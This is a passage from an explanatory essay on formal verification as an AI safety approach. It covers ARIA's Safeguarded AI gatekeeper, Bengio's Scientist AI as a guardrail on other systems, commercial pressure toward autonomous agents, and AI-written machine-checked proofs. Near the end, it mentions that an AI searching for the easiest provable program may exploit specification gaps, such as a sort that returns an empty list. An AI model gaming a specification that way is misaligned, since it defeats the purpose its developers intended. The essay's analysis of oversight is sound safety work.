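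For a future version of Sedasys, the world model might describe how a dose of propofol affects breathing. The specification might require that the chance of a dangerous drop in oxygen stays below one in 1,000, and the verifier would check every dose the controller could choose. The guarantee would hold only for patients who respond as the model predicts. The Sedasys trial excluded people with sleep apnoea, so a proof based on its data might have to exclude them too. Developers could widen the guarantee by modelling more kinds of patient, but this becomes much harder when the system's actions affect markets, computer networks or human behaviour. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can model the physical world precisely enough to get strong guarantees about most of the threats that matter.

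Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has tested part of the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple. The agency originally planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that checks the actions of other AI systems in fields such as electricity grids. In late 2025 it shifted the programme's emphasis from funding a separate organisation to develop the AI to general tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, because commercial models were improving quickly enough to make the separate organisation less necessary. The programme has not yet shown that a guaranteed system can compete commercially with an ordinary one.

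Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework, also proposes limiting what AI systems try to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories about the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

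People could use a Scientist AI for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another system's planned action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail is easier to sell because the customer keeps the more capable system and adds a check, as with a misuse classifier, but the check has to keep up with the system it supervises. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out its answers.

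### Competition from autonomous systems

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a general case against such restrictions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only gives information or advice, while an agent AI acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will win commercially because requiring a person to approve each step makes a system slower and more expensive. Agents should also become more intelligent, since a system learns more if it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power than if it waits for instructions.

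Developments since 2016 support much of this. AI companies now sell agents that complete long programming tasks, and customers pay for them because the agents need less supervision. Medicine is a partial exception, since mammogram software and the Epic sepsis model, which only advise, spread much further than autonomous eye screening. Restricted systems can spread further where law or liability makes autonomy expensive.

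The adopter's calculation gives a rough limit on how much capability a company would give up voluntarily. Suppose an unrestricted system is worth V a year to the company, and a verified one would lose a share d of that value. The verified system also costs K more a year but saves the company its own share of the harm prevented, s × H. Switching pays if:

d < (s × H − K) ÷ V

Suppose the unrestricted system is worth $100 million, the company's share of the harm is $10 million, and verification costs $4 million. The company can then give up at most 6% of the system's value. Even if verification were free, the limit would rise only to 10%.

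In a fast-moving field, 6% is not much. If the value of the best available system grows by 50% a year, a verified system eight weeks behind is 6% less valuable. If customers all choose the best product, a small loss of capability may also remove more than a small share of the value.

If a rule bans unverified systems, the company has to compare the verified system with the next best permitted option. Suppose that option is worth $60 million and is just as safe. The company would then choose the verified system even if it was worth up to 36% less than the unrestricted system, because $64 million minus the $4 million for verification is $60 million. CompCert benefits from a similar comparison in aviation. Sedasys had no such protection, because hospitals could keep using anaesthesiologists.

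### Proofs written by AI

AI could greatly reduce the labour of verification. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. One day after the models found the proof, it had been written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Software proofs use similar tools, and the seL4 team said verification was expensive mainly because the proofs were written by hand. AI could also repair proofs after each change to the code, which would make upkeep cheaper.

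Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step. A company could therefore get around the loss of capability by having an unrestricted AI system write an ordinary program, such as a train controller, along with a proof that the program is correct. The company would then run only the verified program, which has none of the AI's other abilities.

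The assumptions about hardware and the outside world would remain, and someone would still have to choose the specification. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the local smoothing conjecture decades before anyone proved it, but a software developer usually has to write the statement to be proved first, and it can be long. The abstract specification of seL4 took about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code.

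Even a short specification can be wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept it. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. An AI system that searches for the easiest program to prove correct may find such gaps more often than a human programmer, who knows what sorting is for.

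For many uses, people also disagree about what to specify. A machine that gave no propofol would meet a specification that only ruled out causing dangerous drops in oxygen, so a specification for Sedasys would also need to state how deeply to sedate the patient. The FDA permitted only moderate sedation, while some doctors and patients wanted more. AI can make it easier to prove that a machine meets either standard, but regulators, doctors and patients still have to choose between them.
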